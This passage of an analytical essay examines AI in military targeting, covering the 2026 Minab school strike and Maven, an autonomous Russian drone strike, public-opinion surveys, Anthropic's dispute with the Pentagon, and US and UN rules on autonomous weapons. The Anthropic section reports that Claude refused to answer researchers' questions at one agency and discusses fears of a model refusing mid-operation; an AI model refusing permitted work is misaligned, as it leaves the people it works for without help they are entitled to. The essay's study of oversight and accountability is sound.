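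Human approval alone would probably not have saved the British jet, because the crew that shot it down launched the missile themselves, relying on the wrong icon. Approval combined with a working link to headquarters probably would have saved it. A fully autonomous system would have acted on the same wrong classification, as would a system that fired automatically at missiles and required human approval for everything else, since the software had classified these aircraft as missiles. Using no automation might have spared the three airmen, but it would have left troops much more exposed to the ballistic missiles.

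### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. Most accounts mention two missiles, but Just Security describes three strikes.

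The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, which has no Tomahawks. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which had carried out the strike, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. In October, officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from leaks and satellite pictures.

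There is strong evidence that the targeting data was outdated. The United States had listed the site as military, but by 2017 satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base. Pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that in 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the building did not correct the database either.

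People approved the strike, but accounts differ on what warnings they had. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged information as years old, and that commanders in a hurry disregarded the warnings (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff expected Palantir's Maven system to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

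Both accounts could be true. A warning that a record is ten years old means somebody needs to check the target again, but it doesn't identify the target as a school. Much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was that old, so similar warnings probably appeared on many files, and officers may have stopped taking them seriously.

How far AI contributed is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its title from its sources' view. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer writing in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), also thinks flawed intelligence is the more likely cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

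Reports differ on what the software did. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) had reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither claim establishes that software proposed the school as a target.

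Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is not very informative here, because even a perfect system for spotting vehicles in photographs would not have corrected a database entry about a building. Pentagon data published in 2024 put that accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times.

Software can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning if people skip a check because they think the software is doing it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's civilian-harm unit had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. On this evidence, overreliance on AI was probably one of several causes, though only the full report could show how important it was.

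Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The argument about precautions is strong because the United States chose when to start the war and a school is a fixed site. Spending an extra hour on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 25 analysts one 40-hour week.

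A rule that blocked approval until someone had compared the target file with a recent picture would very probably have prevented this strike. A fully autonomous weapon relying on the same record would not have prevented it, although a missile that could recognise a playground and abort might have. Working without AI would have slowed the campaign and perhaps left time to check the target properly, but it would not have corrected the database. In 1999, reviewers working without AI approved the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

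### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts believe that operators had sent it to that station and left the software to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank. These details come from Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the New York Times investigation.

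It is less certain that this drone chose its final target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found the computer and readable recognition software in the wreckage. Rzeczpospolita describes computers in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and The Insider also mentions the wreckage of other drones. If the software came from one of those, investigators are inferring, reasonably, that the July drone worked the same way. Kateryna Bondar was still right to condition her view of the case on the findings being confirmed.

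Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, but McAuliffe does not. They differ mainly over what counts as the target. If the target was the station, people had chosen the attack and the software only completed it, but if it was the propane tank, no person approved it.

The strike may not have been a case of mistaken identity. Local services told reporters that Russia's targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. Three days later, a drone hit another petrol station in the city, killing one person and injuring three, according to UNN. The software apparently failed to steer the drone around a building, but people had already decided to attack a place where customers were likely to be.

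A pilot with live video might have seen the customers and turned away, if his orders allowed it. He might also have steered around the building and hit the propane, which could have killed more people. Neither human approval nor an autonomous search would have reliably protected civilians from a force that wanted to attack petrol stations. A human decision not to send the drone there was the measure most likely to have prevented these deaths.

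### Second checks that use the same bad record

The Patriot crew needed more reason to doubt their machine, while the Vincennes crew needed to pay closer attention to theirs. General advice to trust software more, or to trust it less, would have helped one crew and probably made the other's mistake more likely.

At Minab, the people and the software relied on the same wrong record, so neither trusting nor distrusting the software would have been enough to prevent the mistake. Ten officers could each have spent an hour reading the file, and the school would still have looked like a naval building. This is the extreme case of shared errors, which undermine calculations that assume checks are independent. Semafor makes a similar point, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

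Automated checks can fail for the same reason. In 2025 Palantir engineers demonstrated software that searches for schools, hospitals and homes near a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that users choose the search distance and the data sources, which always include a global list of protected sites. That list can be out of date, so the company suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers.

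Since the Minab strike, Palantir has reportedly added a tool that reviews the intelligence behind a target again and flags anything that would disqualify it. The tool could have caught the mistake if it had access to the system that held the analyst's 2019 note, but otherwise it would have reviewed the same wrong record again.

One way to judge a second check is to ask whether it could still be right if the first record were wrong. A new satellite picture of Minab could be, unlike another signature on the old file. The independent information must also reach someone who can stop the attack. A controller knew about the helicopters in 1994 and an analyst knew about the school in 2019, but their knowledge didn't prevent the attacks.

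### Why accident reports give no error rate

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so they seldom examine the attacks in which the same habits did no harm. Cummings notes that one government investigation of the helicopter shootdown found 130 human errors that contributed to it. Crews had probably made some of those errors on many earlier flights without anyone dying. People looking back may also be tempted to pick one of the 130 and say that fixing it would have saved 26 lives.

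People approve nearly all attacks, so they would approve most of the mistaken ones even if they were very good at catching errors. The fact that people approved most of these attacks is therefore not evidence that human approval makes targeting worse.

The Patriot is an unusual case because someone calculated its rate of mistaken attacks. The US Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the war were attacks on friendly aircraft and called this unacceptable. That figure matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements, if the other nine were against the nine Iraqi missiles. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 percent.

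The rate also depends on the denominator. Allied aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties in that war, so Patriots shot down about one allied aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The 18 percent figure is useful to an officer judging whether the next launch would be a mistake, while the per-sortie rate is useful to a pilot judging whether it is safe to fly.

Prevented mistakes leave few records. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was protecting a convoy in Afghanistan when gunmen in a town opened fire on it. He believed the law allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. Outsiders know about the decision because Cantwell described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine about 15 years later.

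Machines can also prevent mistakes without the public learning of it. A person familiar with Palantir's new tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but nobody has published what they were or whether finding them stopped a strike.

Conspicuous victims are also more likely to prompt an investigation. Governments had to explain the deaths of airline passengers, allied officers and schoolchildren. If a strike kills one farmer behind his house, the army may record him as a fighter and never open an inquiry. Deveraux's proposed database of unintended attacks would miss both that farmer and the attacks that people or software stopped in time. Armies could find some of these missing cases by recording every attack they call off and why, and by investigating a random sample of the strikes they believe went well.

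## What publics, soldiers, developers and governments accept

Voters, soldiers and allies may reject very accurate targeting software, or accept software that often picks the wrong target. Their acceptance is evidence that they consider a way of fighting legitimate, but it is weak evidence of how well the software performs, because most people who give an opinion have never seen an error rate. Acceptance still affects which weapons armies buy and which ones treaties allow.

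### Public opinion in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7.

Three of the uses involved no lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite pictures, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the three lethal uses, the software did progressively more, from identifying possible targets for future air strikes, to suggesting ways to attack during a battle, to running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

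In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the software took over more of the decision, and in every country the fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses.

It was not very unpopular, though. Its average rating fell below the middle of the 1 to 7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) An average close to 4 can mean that most people are lukewarm, or that a country is split between strong supporters and strong opponents.

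The wording probably favored the autonomous system. It described a defensive weapon, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections would have mattered more for an offensive one. It also said the machine destroys "enemy units", so respondents didn't have to consider civilian deaths. Those who gave the system a low score may have objected even to an error-free machine, or may have doubted that this one would hit only enemies.

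The survey can't separate these two objections because it didn't tell respondents how accurate the machine was. Jungherr and colleagues cite Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some opposition comes from moral conviction and some depends on the results people expect. This suggests that better accuracy would win over some opponents but not others.

A survey could measure how many people would accept autonomous weapons only if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a weapon makes as many wrongful attacks as soldiers do, and tell the other half that it makes half as many. If 40 percent of the first group approved and 60 percent of the second, about a fifth of the public would approve because of the lower error rate. The 40 percent of the second group who still disapproved would include people who object in principle and people who did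 not believe the figure, so researchers would have to ask them why.

Jungherr and colleagues measured moral objections directly by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support for it about four times as strongly. People with more hawkish views also supported military AI more.

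Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that someone who fears a powerful technology may want their own army to have it if rival armies do. Another possible explanation is that some respondents give high scores to most statements they read. That habit would make worry about AI appear linked to support for its military use, and could also hide part of the effect of moral objections.

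Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, so opinion varied far more within countries than between them. But the survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and people who live within range of these weapons, or whose relatives do, may see them differently.

### Soldiers' trust

In the experiments on machine advice, Israeli military personnel and West Point cadets both seemed wary of AI, but that does not show whether wariness of targeting software is justified.

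Soldiers who lose trust in a weapon may stop using it. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that after the Patriot system shot down its second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. That protected friendly pilots but removed a defence that had been shooting down Iraqi missiles.

Scharre concludes that armies themselves need rules for AI, because they want weapons that work as intended. He doubts that ethical policies are slowing adoption, and instead blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change in military culture.

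### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its AI model Claude for many national security purposes. But its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small site's summary of a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language. The company refused on 26 February.

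TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports Anthropic's argument that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not dictate how the military runs its operations.

Anthropic's claim was about accuracy, which tests could support or refute, while the Pentagon's was about who should decide. Both could be correct, since Claude might be too unreliable to choose targets and an elected government might still be the right body to make that judgement.

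Both positions also have weaknesses. Voters cannot remove a software company's executives, and the company may know little about the missions its product would serve. But an "any lawful use" clause leaves the department to judge reliability for itself, and its latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

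Anthropic's two prohibitions did not cover software that helps an officer find targets and leaves him to approve the attack. The military used Claude within Maven, and was still using it to support the bombing of Iran in late March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Unlike the objection from dignity, the company's stated objection to full autonomy could disappear if its models improved.

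On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation later that month, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

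On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two cases involved different laws. Lin held that the law in her case applied only to a supplier with a bad motive. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic had no such motive, but held that their law required only a reasonable fear of a security risk. They found the fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The department worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

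The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thought it would probably grant the request.

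The Pentagon feared that Claude would wrongly refuse a task, while Anthropic feared that a model would wrongly carry out an attack. Neither court had to decide how often Claude would make either mistake, so the litigation has produced no evidence about whether Claude could choose targets well.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A new version needs its own review if its software, targets or operating environment differ substantially. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and have clear procedures for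 switching it off.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include those that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming attacks. The defensive exemption covers firing at objects such as missiles, but not at people. It closely matches the cases where the argument from speed is strongest.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this before launch. A commander who decides where and when to send a weapon, and against what kind of target, has exercised judgement over the use of force even if he never sees the specific target it hits.

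The directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons supports this reading, since the procedure would make little sense if a person had to approve every attack. When the Pentagon issued the current version in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

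In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is true only if designing and launching a weapon counts as being in the loop, as it does for Deveraux.

The vague wording is useful because a ship's gun and a drone searching a farming valley need different amounts of supervision. But it also makes it hard to show that a commander used too little judgement. Even if a weapon passed every review, its commander would have no clear standard for how much he must know about the area it will search. Deveraux wants his proposed rules for commanders to fill this gap.

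### Plans to change the American rules

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

The order also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". This worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries. Those countries might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace, so an enemy would have a reason to trick an autonomous weapon into making such an attack. This is a good argument for caution because it should also persuade people who care only about military strength.

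In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. A central register would list failures and near misses, including some of the prevented mistakes that accident investigations leave out.

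A strict reading of the requirement for supervision and manual control would exclude a drone that flies without a radio link. Armies most want autonomy where there is no link, so the Pentagon would probably argue that an automatic abort is enough. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's text still needed the full Congress's approval when Liang wrote. The Senate committee also endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons, so the disagreement is mostly about what conditions to attach.

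The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, many of which could still attack only targets that a person has chosen.

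### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with additional agreements on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject for years. Before a review conference in November 2026, it agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

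The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should bind the states that join it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference used the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". This wording let opponents of a treaty accept the mandate without promising to write one.

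Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to finish one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

Most governments want binding rules. About 100 countries supported them at the conference, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so one member can block a proposal all the others support. At least 35 of the 163 states are not members.

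Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Human Rights Watch suggested after similar talks failed in 2021. Governments did this for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters would not need Russia's or America's consent, but the treaty would not bind either country.

### Which designs each position allows

The table shows what the main positions would allow. It is partly inference, because governments seldom comment on particular designs. None of them has an obvious reason to object to a machine veto, which can only prevent attacks.

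| Position | A person approves each target | A machine searches for objects within set limits | A machine searches for people within set limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed | Allowed, with senior review for most weapons | Allowed, with senior review |
| Russia | Allowed | Allowed if people set the limits or can deactivate the weapon | Same |
| Israel | Allowed | No binding ban | No binding ban |
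| China, as of 2021 | Allowed | Favoured a ban on use, with unclear scope | Same |
| Ukraine's guidelines | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Red Cross | Allowed | Allowed with restrictions if predictable | Not allowed |

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in Geneva. Russia also drew out the talks, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Guardian. Russian and American policies are similarly permissive about designs, but American policy requires much more testing and review. Israel's army says its analysts must examine each target its software helps find, so its stated practice is stricter than Israel's opposition to a treaty might suggest.

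In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China, with the qualification "on use only", among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons. A ban on use alone would let a country develop, build and store fully autonomous weapons. Inspectors would find little to check before a war, and an army could be ready to break the ban on its first day.

LB.ua reports that Ukraine supported a protocol, or was at least open to one, even though it is at war and its manufacturers are developing these weapons. Ukraine's guidelines allow terminal guidance but not an unsupervised search, though the reported tests in Crimea suggest that its army may not follow its diplomatic position under pressure.

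Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, but they did not get far enough to settle which weapons would fall into each group. According to A News, the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone that could attack only radar stations inside a small area might then be legal, while one that searched the same area for fighters would not be. This is a simple way to vary control with the mission, and it applies the strictest rule where recognition is hardest for machines.

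All of these positions would allow software to propose targets as long as a person approves them. A treaty based on the Red Cross's proposal would therefore permit Lavender and Maven, even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each name. It also would not have banned the missile strike that hit the school in Minab, because people had approved the target.

CSIS argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, it could close part of this gap by requiring realistic testing and senior review of the software as well as the drone.
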